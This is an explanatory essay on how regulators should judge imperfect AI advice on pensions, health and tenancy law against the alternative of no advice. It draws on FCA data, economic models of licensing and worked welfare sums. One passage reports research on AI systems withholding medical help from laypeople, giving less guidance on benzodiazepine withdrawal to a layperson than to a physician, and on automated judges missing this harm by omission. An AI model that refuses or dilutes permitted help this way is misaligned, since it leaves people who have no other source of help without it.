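# Regulating imperfect AI advice when the alternative is no advice

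## What counts as advice, and who goes without it

Most countries regulate advice about money, health and the law. Legislators decide who may give it, regulators set standards for those who do, and clients can usually complain and claim compensation if it goes wrong. Professionals pass the cost of meeting these standards on to their clients, and many people with a problem never see a professional. Many of them can now ask a general-purpose AI system, meaning a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers questions on any subject and is not sold as an adviser. Regulators have to decide how good those answers need to be and what to compare them with.

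Take a 58-year-old woman who rents a flat in Leeds. She has £40,000 in a pension from an old job and does not know how best to draw on it. She has had a cough for five weeks. Her landlord has ignored her complaints about damp since the autumn.

For the pension, she could pay a qualified adviser to study her circumstances, recommend a product and take responsibility for the recommendation, but she probably won't. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, surveyed advice firms in 2025 and found that the typical client has £250,000 in assets and brings the firm £2,000 a year. A £2,000 bill would take a twentieth of her pension in the first year. She is more likely to book a free session with Pension Wise, a government-backed service for people aged 50 and over, whose staff explain the options but don't tell her which to pick.

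She can have the cough examined for free, because the National Health Service doesn't charge to see a doctor. But she first has to decide that the cough is worth a phone call, and then get an appointment.

The damp is a harder problem. Her landlord has a legal duty to keep the building in repair, the council can send an inspector, and she can sue without a lawyer. A solicitor would handle the case, but she may not be able to afford the fee. Legal aid, the state's contribution to lawyers' bills, covers disrepair only where the home's condition poses a serious risk to health or safety, and only for tenants with low incomes and few savings. So she will probably ring a charity such as Citizens Advice or Shelter, or write to the landlord herself.

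Regulated advice is advice that only an authorised person or firm may give. In UK finance, that means a personal recommendation on a specific product. Guidance is general information or help that does not include such a recommendation. Pension Wise, for example, offers guidance. The perimeter is the legal line between activities a regulator controls and those it does not.

Redress is a formal route to compensation when advice causes loss. If an authorised adviser moves a saver's pension into an unsuitable investment, she can take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm has since collapsed. She has neither option if her brother-in-law talks her into the same investment.

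The counterfactual is what a person would have done without the advice, which is hard to observe. A working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, in *Please advise me* (2025), cites research in which people who took professional financial advice between 2001 and 2006 had gained nearly £48,000 more in assets after ten years than people who took none. How much of that difference the advice caused depends on how similar the two groups were beforehand, and people who hire advisers tend to have already been paying attention to their money.

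The FCA's guidance on targeted support compares a service with no service, whereas the usual comparison is with the best service available. Under this regime, in force since April 2026, authorised firms can make suggestions designed for groups of similar customers. The FCA proposed guidance that firms should offer the service only if they had reasonable grounds to expect a better outcome for the client than without it. The final wording, in *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025), changed "better outcomes" to "better position". The FCA meant the guidance to steer firms' intentions and never proposed to judge individual suggestions by it.

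### Where the perimeter lies

In UK finance the perimeter depends mostly on what the adviser tells the client. A firm that already holds authorisation for other business, such as a bank or a pension provider, gives regulated advice on investments only when it makes a personal recommendation. Under the FCA's *PERG 8.30B Personal recommendations*, part of the regulator's guidance on the perimeter, a recommendation is personal if it meets all of these conditions:

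1. The firm makes it to someone in their capacity as an investor or potential investor, or to that person's agent.
2. It concerns a particular investment, and whether to buy, sell, hold or exchange it or exercise a right attached to it.
3. The firm either presents it as suitable for that person or bases it on their circumstances.
4. The firm does not issue it exclusively to the public.

A firm can meet the suitability condition without using the word "suitable". If it shows a customer several funds and marks one with the phrase "people like you tend to buy this product", the FCA treats that as an implicit recommendation, even if the fund is a poor fit or the firm privately thinks it is. A disclaimer can help, but it is unlikely to work if the customer could reasonably expect the firm to have taken her circumstances into account.

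The guidance draws a finer line for websites. If a site lists every low-risk product the firm sells when a customer ticks "low risk", the FCA regards it as a kind of index. A site that takes in a large range of personal information, combines it in a complicated way and shows each customer a tailored result can be making personal recommendations, even though anyone can open the site. A chat in which the tenant types in her age, her pension and her plans and gets back the name of a fund looks much more like the tailored site than the index.

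The definition of regulated advice is broader for people and firms without authorisation. Under the FCA's *PERG 8.24 Advising on investments*, their advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment counts whether or not it is personal. An authorised bank may therefore tell its customers that a certain fund is good value without giving regulated advice, while a start-up with no authorisation could need the FCA's permission to do the same. Anyone can generally discuss types of investment without giving regulated advice. In an example from the FCA's *PERG 8.26 The investment must be a particular investment*, a firm can discuss the merits of investing in Japan rather than Europe, but if it goes on to name a Japanese share, the earlier discussion becomes part of the regulated activity too.

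Health is different because the law mostly regulates people and products, much more than the content of advice. Anyone in the UK may tell a neighbour what a five-week cough could mean, but it is illegal to pose as a registered doctor, and only doctors and other qualified prescribers may authorise prescription-only medicines. Medical practice laws in American states go further and generally forbid unlicensed people to diagnose or treat disease.

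In both the UK and the US, software falls under the rules on medical devices if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Regulators infer that intention largely from how the maker describes and markets the product. An app sold for checking moles therefore has to meet the device rules, while a general-purpose system may fall outside them even if it gives identical advice about the same mole.

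England and Wales reserve little legal work for lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities: appearing in court for someone else, conducting litigation, preparing certain documents such as those that transfer land, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Legal advice is not one of them. Apart from a few fields with their own licensing, such as immigration, anyone can charge tenants for advice about damp, provided they do not call themselves a solicitor. This openness leaves gaps in redress. The Legal Ombudsman takes complaints about regulated lawyers, so a tenant who pays an unregulated adviser and gets bad advice has to rely on ordinary consumer law and the courts.

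Every US state bans the unauthorised practice of law, and most count applying the law to a particular person's facts as practice. Breaking the ban is a crime in many states. In much of the United States, a volunteer who tells a tenant which defence to raise against an eviction runs a legal risk that a volunteer in England does not.

Cheap, imperfect help faces quite different barriers depending on the problem. The tenant could legally get advice about her damp from almost anyone, but the same helper would need authorisation to tell her, as a business, which fund to put her pension in.

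### How many people go without

An advice gap consists of the people who would benefit from advice but do not get it, because it is too expensive or in short supply, or because they do not know they need it. The main difficulty in measuring the gap is that surveys can easily identify people who had no advice, but researchers can only guess which of them would have done better with it.

The best count for finance comes from the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025). Researchers interviewed 17,950 adults from a random sample of UK addresses between February and June 2024. In the previous twelve months, 8.6% of adults, or 4.6 million people, had received regulated advice on investments, pension saving or retirement planning, up from 6.2% in 2017. In *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026), Sheldon Mills, who led a review for the FCA, describes this group as the 9% who use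 "traditional advice", but the survey total includes automated online advice, which 1.5% of adults had used.

Better-off people are more likely to take advice. In the FCA's sample, 19% of people who owned their home outright had taken advice, compared with 3% of renters. The share was 13% in households with incomes of £50,000 or more and 4% in those with incomes below £15,000.

None of this makes the other 91% a gap, since plenty of them have nothing to invest and no decision to make. The FCA has several narrower measures, and they do not agree, because they count different things:

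| Measure | People |
|---|---|
| Consumers the FCA estimates are underserved by the markets for advice and guidance | about 23 million |
| Unadvised adults who may need support, by the survey's definition | 15.8 million |
| Consumers saving too little for retirement | 12.5 million |
| Unadvised adults with £10,000 or more, all of it in cash | 7.0 million |

The FCA uses the 23 million figure in its public case for reform, but the 15.8 million figure is easier to interpret. It counts people without advice who have at least £10,000 to invest, or who have at least £10,000 in a defined contribution pension (a pot whose value depends on what went in and how it grew) and expect to draw on it or plan to retire within two years. The tenant in Leeds would be one of them. But meeting the threshold shows only that someone has enough money for advice to be relevant, and the figure leaves out everyone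 with less, including people who mainly need help with debt. The 7.0 million figure, from a consultation paper by the FCA (2025), comes closest to counting people who are making a mistake, though some of them will have good reasons to hold cash.

Researchers measure legal need more directly by asking people about problems they have had. The Legal Services Board's *Online survey of individuals’ handling of legal issues in England and Wales* asked more than 17,000 adults about 34 legal issues between October and December 2023. The Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers there, reports that 32% of people with a legal need had an unmet one. Two-thirds of adults had faced at least one legal issue in the previous four years, so New Law Journal's *Legal needs not being met* (2024) puts unmet need at more than 22% of the whole population.

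The 32% is wider than an advice gap because it includes people whose problem dragged on too long. A closer measure is the 20% of people with a legal need who failed to get professional help. Unmet need was highest for family problems, at 40%, and lowest for injuries, at 27%. It was also higher in households with less than £32,000 a year and among people whose disability limits their daily activities a lot. The fieldwork is three years old and caught only the start of public use of AI chatbots. Legal Futures' *People becoming less likely to seek professional help with legal issues* noted that people were already less likely to seek professional help than in the 2019 survey.

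The health gap is harder to put in one number. Seeing a family doctor is free in the UK, so the gap there is mostly one of delay, among people who wait for an appointment, give up trying to get one or never ring. Waiting lists record only those who joined them. If the tenant waits another two months to call about her cough, no list will show that she went without advice, and those months could matter more to her than anything that happens to her pension. Price also matters for dentistry and for prescriptions in England, and far more in the United States, where people put off care to avoid the bill.

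### Why they go without

The FCA asked 2,263 people in its group of 15.8 million why they had not used a regulated adviser, allowing several reasons. Sixty per cent gave an answer that amounted to not needing one. Twenty-two per cent had not thought about it or not got round to it, and 22% could get support elsewhere. Sixteen per cent cited problems of access, such as not knowing how to find an adviser, 14% cited fees and 13% cited a lack of confidence or trust.

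That 60% makes it hard to treat the whole group as a gap. Some of these people are surely right, and 29% of the group had decided they could make any decisions on their own. Others may have a need they don't recognise. Among unadvised people with more than £10,000 held entirely in cash, over half told the FCA that they had not thought, or not really thought, about investing. The same thing happens in law. A tenant who thinks damp is just bad luck, for example, does not look for a housing adviser. In the Legal Services Board's survey, unmet need was most strongly linked to not understanding one's rights at the outset and not knowing where to find good information.

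People who do not see a need for advice won't respond to a lower price. Someone has to approach them, or prompt them when the decision comes up.

Price matters to others, but not in a simple way. In the FCA's group, 68% would pay for advice at a reasonable cost, but only 37% felt they understood its cost well. Asked how they would handle a £100,000 inheritance, 36% would consider a one-off session with a local adviser for £1,500. Only 19% would consider simplified advice from an automated service at £500 a year, and 76% would consider a free website that set out the options and let them choose. The question was hypothetical, and people are poor judges of what they would do with money they do not have. Still, the automated service was the less popular of the two paid options that involved a single recommendation, so cutting the price of advice will not by itself bring people in.

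The supply of advisers also limits who gets advice. The FCA counts about 31,000 financial advisers, each typically serving 150 clients. At that rate, serving 15.8 million people would take roughly 105,000 advisers, more than three times the present number. *Please advise me* reports that advisers generally do not take on people with low incomes or modest wealth. Authorised firms that could offer a lighter service hold back for fear of crossing the regulatory perimeter. In law, people with an unmet need most commonly said they had no professional help because they could not find anyone able or willing to give it.

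The remedies for a shortage are more professionals, more work per professional, or permission for less qualified people and machines to do part of the job. The FCA finalised rules partly of this kind on 2 December 2026, in *Simplifying the pensions and investment advice rules* (2026). From 2 June 2027 they will let firms advise on one need without assessing a client's entire finances, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026).

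Distrust calls for a different response. In the FCA's unadvised group, 24% did not trust advisers to act in their clients' best interests and 39% did not think advisers were unbiased. The actuaries' working party notes that among people who had taken advice, 58% had high trust in their adviser and 13% had low trust, and suggests that the perception may be worse than the reality. That may be so, but people who distrust advisers rarely hire one, so the clients who answered were already more inclined to trust them.

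A regulator can try to build trust in advice by raising standards or removing conflicts of interest, as the UK did when it banned commission on investment advice from the end of 2012. But these measures can make price or supply a bigger obstacle, since clients who used to pay through commission hidden in the product now have to pay a visible fee.

Of these causes, a general-purpose AI system helps most with price and supply, because it costs little or nothing and is available at any hour. It does much less for someone who never thinks to ask for advice. Its users also lack the redress that comes with an authorised adviser, and Mills reports that only around two in five people could correctly identify the level of protection that applies when they use such tools for financial advice.

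Regulators therefore have to decide how good AI advice must be before they allow it to reach people who would otherwise have none. They also have to decide how to weigh the benefit to those people against the harm to others who would have seen a professional but use AI instead.

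## When a lower standard of advice does more good than a higher one

A minimum standard keeps bad advisers away from clients but makes the remaining ones more expensive. Since the 1970s economists have tried to work out when the protection is worth the higher price. Most of them wrote about doctors, lawyers or manufactured goods, but with a few changes their reasoning also applies to advice from software.

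### What a quality floor does

Imagine a town where clients cannot tell good financial advisers from bad ones. A third of the advisers are poor, and a session with one is worth £200 to a typical client. A third are middling, with sessions worth £600, and a third are good, with sessions worth £1,000. To stay in business, a poor adviser has to charge £100 a session, a middling one £450 and a good one £650.

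Clients who can't tell good advisers from poor ones will pay no more than the average value, £600. That is too little for the good advisers, so they find other work. The average value drops to £400, and the middling advisers leave too. Only the poor advisers remain, charging about £100 for advice worth £200, although many people in the town would gladly have paid £650 for advice worth £1,000.

If the government bans the poor advisers, the average session becomes worth £800 to the typical client, so the good advisers can charge £650 and return to the market. The typical client ends up £150 ahead instead of £100. A client with three-quarters as much at stake does worse. She used to pay £100 for a session worth £150 to her. Now she would have to pay £650 for one worth £600, so she gets no advice.

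George Akerlof described this kind of unravelling in 1970, using second-hand cars. In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland showed that it happens generally where sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers don't, and asked whether a legal minimum quality would help. In his model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and better practitioners can earn more elsewhere. If everyone up to quality q* stays in the market, the average quality is q*/2, so the price reflects only half the quality of the best practitioner still working. A legal minimum of L raises the average to (q* + L)/2, which raises the price and brings in better practitioners, but everyone below L has to stop practising.

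The blog Healthcare Economist works through the algebra and lists three conditions that favour a minimum standard: buyers care a lot about quality, demand does not fall much when the price rises, and extra quality is cheap to supply. Financial advice does badly on the last condition, because extra quality mostly takes more of a qualified person's time. Leland assumed that buyers had no cheaper way to learn about quality, such as a certificate. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that the case for a minimum standard weakens further if suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising. Leland thought that a profession allowed to set its own standard would probably set it too high, since its members gain from keeping competitors out.

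Shapiro (1986), in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, found that compulsory training for practitioners tends to benefit clients who value quality highly at the expense of those who don't. It can still raise the total benefit if clients can't see how much training a practitioner has. If they can see it, compulsory training makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

An earlier working paper explains where the gain to demanding clients comes from. In Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a firm with a good name can always cheat: it can do the cheapest legal work for one period, charge the full price and leave. Clients have to pay a premium large enough to make honesty the better business. The price of good work is therefore

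price = cost + r × (cost − cost of the legal minimum)

where r is larger when clients buy rarely or take a long time to notice bad work. Pension advice does poorly on both counts, since a person may take it once and find out fifteen years later whether it was any good. Say that proper advice costs £1,000 to provide, the legal minimum costs £200 and r is 0.5. The price is £1,400. If the regulator raises the minimum to work that costs £600, cheating saves the firm less and the price of proper advice falls to £1,200. Demanding clients save £200, and anyone who wanted the £200 version has to find at least £600.

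A minimum standard can also benefit everybody under some conditions. In Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), the standard forces low-quality firms to improve. High-quality firms improve too, to stay distinct, but the standard has narrowed the range of quality over which firms can differ, so they compete harder on price. Prices fall relative to quality, and more people buy. This result requires that firms compete on price and that their spending on quality is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not depend on the number of customers. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), where firms compete over quantity instead, even a mild standard reduces total welfare.

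Ronnen's assumptions don't fit human advice well, because each new client takes up more of an adviser's time. They fit software better, because a company can pay once to test and correct an AI system's answers on pensions and spread the cost over millions of users. A minimum standard that prices people out of human advice could therefore add very little to the price of AI advice, as long as several companies can afford to meet it and compete with each other. If the standard requires a qualified person to approve each answer, however, each new client again adds to the cost.

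Evidence from licensed trades suggests that licensing causes a modest overall loss. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some American states license and others do not. They estimate that licensing reduces the combined value that workers and customers get from an occupation by 12%. Customers pay more but also value the service more, which offsets 80% of the price rise. The results look better in occupations that more states license, and the comparison provides little evidence about medicine or law, which every state licenses. Cox and Foster reviewed occupational regulation for the Federal Trade Commission and found that licensing frequently raises prices and that many restrictions do not seem to improve quality.

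### Choosing between real alternatives

No rule could have given the people in the invented town good advice at the price a poor adviser charged. The economist Harold Demsetz thought his colleagues often forgot such limits. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), he accused Kenneth Arrow of a "nirvana approach", which looks for gaps between the world and an ideal (Econlib, *Harold Demsetz*). He recommended a different method, in which "the relevant choice is between alternative real institutional arrangements" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *The Nirvana Approach*, 2023).

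Demsetz thought the nirvana approach invited three mistakes, all of which are easy to make about AI advice. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to assume that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement has faults. A chatbot may well give the tenant in Leeds a worse answer about her pension than a qualified adviser would, but she was not going to see one. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat a remedy as though it cost nothing, for example by demanding a higher standard without asking who could still afford to meet it. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on behaviour that people don't show, as in a rule that depends on users reading a disclaimer and then ringing a solicitor.

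Supporters of AI advice can make these mistakes too. The tenant can book a free session with Pension Wise, so comparing a chatbot's answer with no help at all would overstate the chatbot's benefit. The answer should be compared with what she would otherwise have done, which is likely to differ for each of her three problems.

### Two models of biased advice

Advisers with a conflict of interest look bad next to an ideal adviser. Two models in the *Journal of Finance* instead compare their clients' results with how those clients would have done without them.

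Professional fund managers on average do worse than the market after fees, and in some studies their clients trail an index fund by 2% a year once all advice and distribution costs are included. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) propose that people hire these managers anyway because many savers are too nervous to buy shares alone and will do so only with someone they trust. This trust comes from personal contact, advertising and familiarity, not past results.

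In the model, each saver divides her money between a safe account and a risky investment that pays R more on average. Alone, she is so anxious that she leaves everything in the safe account. A trusted manager reduces the anxiety. Two managers compete for clients, but each client trusts one of them more, and moving to the other would bring back some of the worry. This lets both managers charge for access to something that costs them nothing extra to provide. The fee is

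fee = θ/(1 + θ) × R/2

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much clients' trust in the rival manager varies. If θ is 0, clients trust both equally and competition drives the fee to zero. If θ is 1, the managers take a quarter of R.

Say shares return four percentage points a year more than the bank and θ is 1. On £10,000 the extra return is £400, of which the manager takes £100 and the client keeps £300. She earns £100 less than if she had bought an index fund without a manager, but £300 more than if she had left the money in the bank. In the model, the discomfort of bearing risk cancels half of that £300 gain, leaving her £150 better off.

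This depends on the saver being unwilling to invest without help. The model assumes the extreme case, in which she takes no risk alone, but the authors note that the result also holds if she would merely take less risk alone. They also count the comfort of trusting an adviser as a real benefit. They argue that even clients whose trust is misplaced may be better off because they earn a higher return, but the authors do not fully analyze that case.

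The result also depends on clients having realistic expectations. Managers' fees are a share of the return clients expect, so when clients wrongly believe that last year's winners will keep winning, managers earn more from fashionable funds. They gain by offering more of those funds and have no reason to correct the mistake. Strong trust makes this worse, because clients who would never leave their manager can't punish him for it.

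In *Trust and Delegated Investing*, Weber, Germann and Loos tested in a laboratory the central idea that trust leads people to invest more. Participants played a game that measured how trustworthy each money manager was, and then invested through the managers. They took substantially more risk with the more trustworthy ones, even when those managers charged more. This fits data from an Oregon retirement plan, in which savers who used advisers held riskier portfolios than similar savers who did not. Both findings support the idea, but neither shows that the investors were better off. Shleifer and Vishny co-founded a money management firm, in which Vishny still had a stake when their paper came out.

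If Gennaioli and colleagues are right, advisers partly sell the confidence to act, which accuracy tests don't measure. A chatbot that gives a nervous saver that confidence could do her a lot of good even if its advice is ordinary. But it could also agree with whatever she already believes, as the managers in their account do.

In *The Market for Conflicted Advice*, Chang and Szydlowski (2020) model advisers who earn money only if the client invests. Advisers therefore slant their advice, and clients, who know exactly what they are doing, discount it. Chang (2019), in *Fee Regulation for Financial Advisors*, gives the example of a buyer who hears from an estate agent that a house is easily worth $400,000 and assumes it is worth less. In the model, each client picks the adviser whose information is most useful after that discount. Each adviser can take only one client, and there are fewer advisers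 than clients.

The shortage of advisers determines how well off a client is. An adviser has to treat his client just well enough that he would not profit from replacing her with the next person in the queue, and rules about fees don't change the queue. If the regulator caps his fee, he gives worse information, and if it makes him tell the truth and charge openly, he gives better information but raises his price. Either way, the client ends up exactly as well off as before. A ban on commissions, which product providers pay to advisers who recommend their products, would therefore improve the advice without changing her welfare.

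The least informed clients are the easiest to mislead, so every adviser wants them and has to offer something to attract them. They gain more than any other clients from taking advice instead of investing alone, but they still receive worse information than better-informed clients and earn lower returns. Low returns among people who take advice are therefore poor evidence that the advice did them no good. In this model, teaching the least informed does help, and it also benefits the other clients because it eases the competition for advisers.

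This result depends mostly on clients seeing through the bias and on advisers being scarce. A client who took the $400,000 at face value could gain a good deal from a ban. When advisers outnumber clients in Chang and Szydlowski's model, a higher fee from product providers makes every client worse off by the same amount. AI advice looks much more like that case, since a chatbot can serve everyone who asks. If so, regulators have more reason to ban commission for AI systems than for human advisers. The model also takes the number of advisers as fixed, so it doesn't cover what happens if a ban leads advisers to retire or drop their smaller clients, which was the main worry about the UK's ban.

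### Adding up the gains and losses

For AI advice, the trade-off between quality and reach fits into one line:

change in welfare = u·a − s·(p − a)

AI advice has u new users, who would otherwise have had no advice, and s switchers, who would otherwise have used a professional. The net values of AI advice and professional advice are a and p. Net value is the average benefit to users, minus harm and fees, compared with no advice.

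Suppose AI advice attracts 50 new users, who would otherwise get no advice, and 3 switchers, who would otherwise see a professional. Suppose also that professional advice is worth £100 per person and AI advice £40. The new users gain 50 × £40 = £2,000, and the switchers lose 3 × £60 = £180. The net gain is £1,820, even though the AI advice is worth less than half as much as a professional's.

AI advice could be much worse than that and still do good overall, because with these numbers of users the break-even value of a is about £5.70. In general, AI advice does good overall as long as the share of switchers among its users is smaller than a divided by p. Here a/p is 40%, and switchers make up only 6% of users. Who uses a system can therefore matter as much as how accurate it is. A chatbot that helps tenants who never see a solicitor could still harm people who used to have one.

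All this assumes that a is an average over all outcomes for users, including rare disasters. Suppose the advice is usually worth £40 but sometimes leads to a £2,500 loss, perhaps because someone cashes in a pension and gets a tax bill, or misses a court deadline.

| Chance of a £2,500 loss | Net value of AI advice (a) | New users | Switchers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £40 | +£2,000 | −£180 | +£1,820 |
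| 1% | £15 | +£750 | −£255 | +£495 |
| 2% | −£10 | −£500 | −£330 | −£830 |

The total turns negative when the chance of such a loss rises above about 1.4%, and a regulator would have trouble telling 1% from 2%. If the true chance were 2%, a trial with 100 users would still have a 13% probability of recording no such loss. It would take about 220 users without one to be reasonably confident that the chance was below 1.4%, and some losses would not show up for years. A high score for typical answers would not settle the matter either, because those answers bring the £40 gain and their score doesn't measure how often the losses occur.

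*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) suggests insurance against errors in AI legal advice. Insurance would protect the unlucky user, for whom £2,500 may be more than all her savings, but it would not reduce total losses. If the chance of losing £2,500 is 2%, the insurer would have to charge each user at least £50 to cover its claims, which is more than the advice is worth. At 1%, the premium would be about £25, leaving each new user £15 better off and nobody ruined. Users could also learn about the risk from the premium. The paper observes that people without a lawyer have great difficulty judging how likely an AI system is to be wrong or how much an error would cost them, whereas an insurer has a strong reason to find out.

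Advice can also change how much people check for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who gets an AI answer and then decides how much effort to put into finding out more. A more informative answer can discourage her from checking before it is accurate enough to replace the check, which makes her final decision worse. Her choice is reasonable, because checking takes time and the answer has already reduced her uncertainty. If a chatbot tells the tenant that her cough is probably viral, and she would otherwise have rung the surgery, the value of the advice has to account for the call she didn't make, which a count of correct answers would leave out.

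The same arithmetic applies to a rule that raises standards among professionals but drives some of their clients away. Suppose 100 clients each receive advice worth £60, a total of £6,000. If the rule raises the value of the advice to £80 but only 80 clients remain, the total is £6,400, a gain of £400. The rule would break even with 75 clients, and with 70 the total would fall by £400.

That £400 is the £1,600 gained by the 80 who stayed minus the £1,200 lost by the 20 who left. The two groups are Shapiro's two kinds of client, and those who leave will often be the poorer ones. Anyone who thinks a pound is worth a third more to those who left than to those who stayed would conclude that the rule's gains and losses cancel out.

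Holding professionals to a high standard does less harm when people have a decent, cheap substitute such as AI advice. If the 20 who left can turn to a chatbot worth £40 to them, they lose £20 each instead of £60, and the rule's gain rises from £400 to £1,200.

### Objections to judging by the total

Allowing weaker AI advice can also reduce inequality, which a total doesn't measure. If better-off people see a solicitor while tenants ask a chatbot, the law has in effect approved second-class help for the poor. But advice already divides people by income, as the FCA's survey showed, and most people in poorer households have no adviser to lose. With the numbers above, the gap between a person with a professional and a person without one is £100, and AI advice for the second person would reduce it to £60. Someone who cares about equality for its own sake should prefer the smaller gap.

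It also matters who would use AI and who would go to a human expert. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) predicts that AI will serve consumers with standard needs while human experts concentrate on complex cases and on people who value human contact. That division would be sensible, but people's choices could easily depend on money instead. If the tenant's damp claim turns out to be complicated, she still won't be able to afford a solicitor.

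Licensed advice is not always high quality either. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* describes American licensing agencies as usually keener to prosecute unlicensed practitioners than to discipline licensed ones. The objection that a lower standard creates a two-tier system is strongest when the people who switch from human advisers to AI are poor. If a charity closes its housing desk because tenants can ask a chatbot, the tenants who lose a human adviser are the people the chatbot was supposed to help.

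Most people believe to some degree that causing harm is worse than failing to help, and doctors have the maxim "first, do no harm". Psychologists call one form of this intuition omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from action more harshly than equal harm from inaction. *OMIT the Action* (2026), which traces the idea to experiments published in 1990 and 1991, found the same tendency in all eight language models it tested, though its strength varied widely. Calling this a bias implies that the distinction has no moral weight, but many philosophers think it has some.

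The sum can include that weight. In the case with a 1% chance of a £2,500 loss, the total was +£495. If each pound lost through bad advice counts as two, the total falls to −£830, the same as the unweighted total at a 2% chance. It turns negative at any weight above about 1.4. So a moderate preference for avoiding harm can reverse the result when the net gain is small. But when the chance of a serious loss is one in a thousand, AI advice comes out ahead even at a weight of ten.

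It's less clear that the preference favours a ban. A regulator who permits AI advice does not give it, and the user chooses to ask for it, whereas a ban stops a willing person from getting help. Frye's *What Could Justify Occupational Licensing Requirements?* treats licensing as a restriction on freedom that needs a justification, and argues that most justifications face severe problems. The best answer to Frye on AI advice is that a user's choice means little if she cannot judge what she is choosing, which is the difficulty with legal and medical questions.

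A strict rule against harm can also fail to identify a best option when there are more than two. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows, with an example of three tuberculosis treatments, that minimising harm to individuals can rank the options in a circle. The same could happen with advice. Suppose there are three equal groups of people. The first does best with a professional, then AI, then no advice. The second does best with AI, then no advice, then a professional, whose fee would use up their savings. The third does best with no advice, then a professional, then AI.

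Moving everyone from a professional to AI harms two of the three groups, so the rule ranks the professional above AI. Moving everyone from AI to no advice also harms two groups, so the rule ranks AI above no advice. But moving everyone from no advice to a professional harms two groups too, so the rule ranks no advice above the professional. Whichever option the regulator picks, the rule ranks another above it. The formula cannot produce such a cycle because it compares the average result under each option.

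Regulators have an incentive to be strict because people blame them for harm they permitted and hardly ever for help they prevented. A saver who lost her pension on a chatbot's advice can tell a newspaper about it, but a saver who never got any advice has no story to tell. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) puts illustrative numbers on this kind of blame for a clinician who uses AI to look for cancer. Missing a cancer because she relied on the AI counts as −30, and catching one thanks to the AI counts as +5. On those weights, the AI has to catch six extra cancers to make up for each one it leads her to miss, even though the patients have the same amount at stake.

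AI developers face similar pressures. *IatroBench* (2026) measures the harm that AI systems do by withholding medical help. One of its questions concerns withdrawal from benzodiazepines, sedatives that can be dangerous to stop suddenly. Answers to a layperson scored 2.0 for harm by omission, where higher is worse, and answers to a physician scored 0.2. The layperson, who was less likely to have other help, got less help from the AI. An automated judge rated as harmless 86.6% of the answers that a more structured evaluation had marked as harmful by omission, so developers who rely on such judges could miss most of the harm their caution causes.

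Fear of blame might make a regulator too strict. That doesn't justify the strictness, but there are some reasons for caution. Harm usually comes with a complainant and documents, whereas evidence of benefit often comes from the company selling the service, so it makes some sense to believe evidence of harm more readily. Voters also want strictness. The blog Overcoming Bias cites a figure of 95% for the share of people who think doctors should need a licence, and notes that minimum standards have strong support even though they limit choice. A regulator can at least show the downside of a strict rule by publishing an estimate of how many people it will leave without advice. The FCA did something close to this when it estimated how many people the advice market underserves.

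Campaigners for legal aid and public health services worry that ministers may stop paying for lawyers and doctors if chatbots are good enough. The formula can account for this by counting people who lose a funded service as switchers. If AI advice is worth £40 and professional advice £100, the gain to 50 new users disappears once 34 people have to use AI instead of a professional. A government that closed a busy law centre because AI was available could quickly pass that number.

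Banning AI advice would help only if it restored funding for professional advice. In the original example, a ban gives up £1,820, while professional advice for all 50 new users would be worth £5,000. The ban is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of funding that advice from zero to more than 36%. Recent history in England and Wales gives little reason to expect that. Parliament took most housing disrepair cases out of legal aid in 2013, nearly ten years before ChatGPT existed, even though there was no cheap alternative.

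## What happened after the UK banned commission on investment advice

Until the end of 2012, most people in the UK who took investment advice were not billed for it. The company whose product the adviser recommended paid the adviser a commission and recovered the money through the charges on the product. If someone put £10,000 into a fund, the adviser might receive £300 at the start and £50 a year for as long as the saver held the fund. Savers paid for the advice through the product's charges, but many thought it was free.

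Commission made it possible for advisers to take on small clients. Advising someone with £10,000 takes nearly as much work as advising someone with £100,000. At 3%, the smaller saver brings in £300 and the larger one £3,000, which can cover the loss on the smaller. Many people could afford advice only because other clients paid too much for theirs, according to a commentator in Morningstar's *Is There Still an Advice Gap?*

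Commission also gave advisers a reason to recommend the wrong product. Insurers paid generous commission on investment bonds, which hold an investment inside a life insurance policy, while many index funds paid none. An adviser who recommended the cheaper product could earn nothing.

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, launched the Retail Distribution Review in 2006 to deal with this, and most of its rules took effect on 31 December 2012. From then on, product companies could not pay advisers commission for new recommendations. Advisers had to agree a charge with each client in advance and say whether they were independent or restricted to certain products or providers. They also needed a qualification roughly equal to the first year of a degree, up from A-level standard.

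The ban did not cover mortgages or ordinary insurance, and advisers could keep receiving commission on investments they had sold before it took effect. Commission still made up 56% of firms' revenue from retail investments in 2013, falling to 16% in 2019. Most firms chose to charge only when the client went ahead with an investment. Advisers no longer earned more by recommending one fund over another, but they could still lose their fee by telling a client to pay off a mortgage instead of investing. Advisers in Chang and Szydlowski's model face the same conflict.

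All these rules took effect together and applied to every adviser in the country. An adviser who retired that December might have left because of the exams, the loss of commission or his age. Oxera's *Buying investment products from 2012* drew on a survey of firms before the change and identified both the qualifications and the end of commission as reasons to leave. The 2013 figures therefore show the combined effect of the rules and whatever else was happening in the market that year.

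### What advisers sold and what it cost

The FCA hired the consultancy Europe Economics to assess the reforms after two years, and published its summary in *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). The consultants compared the market before and after the rules, using FCA data, interviews with firms, market research, a consumer survey and a separate estimate of the supply of advice. They had no comparison group and thought it was too early for a definitive verdict.

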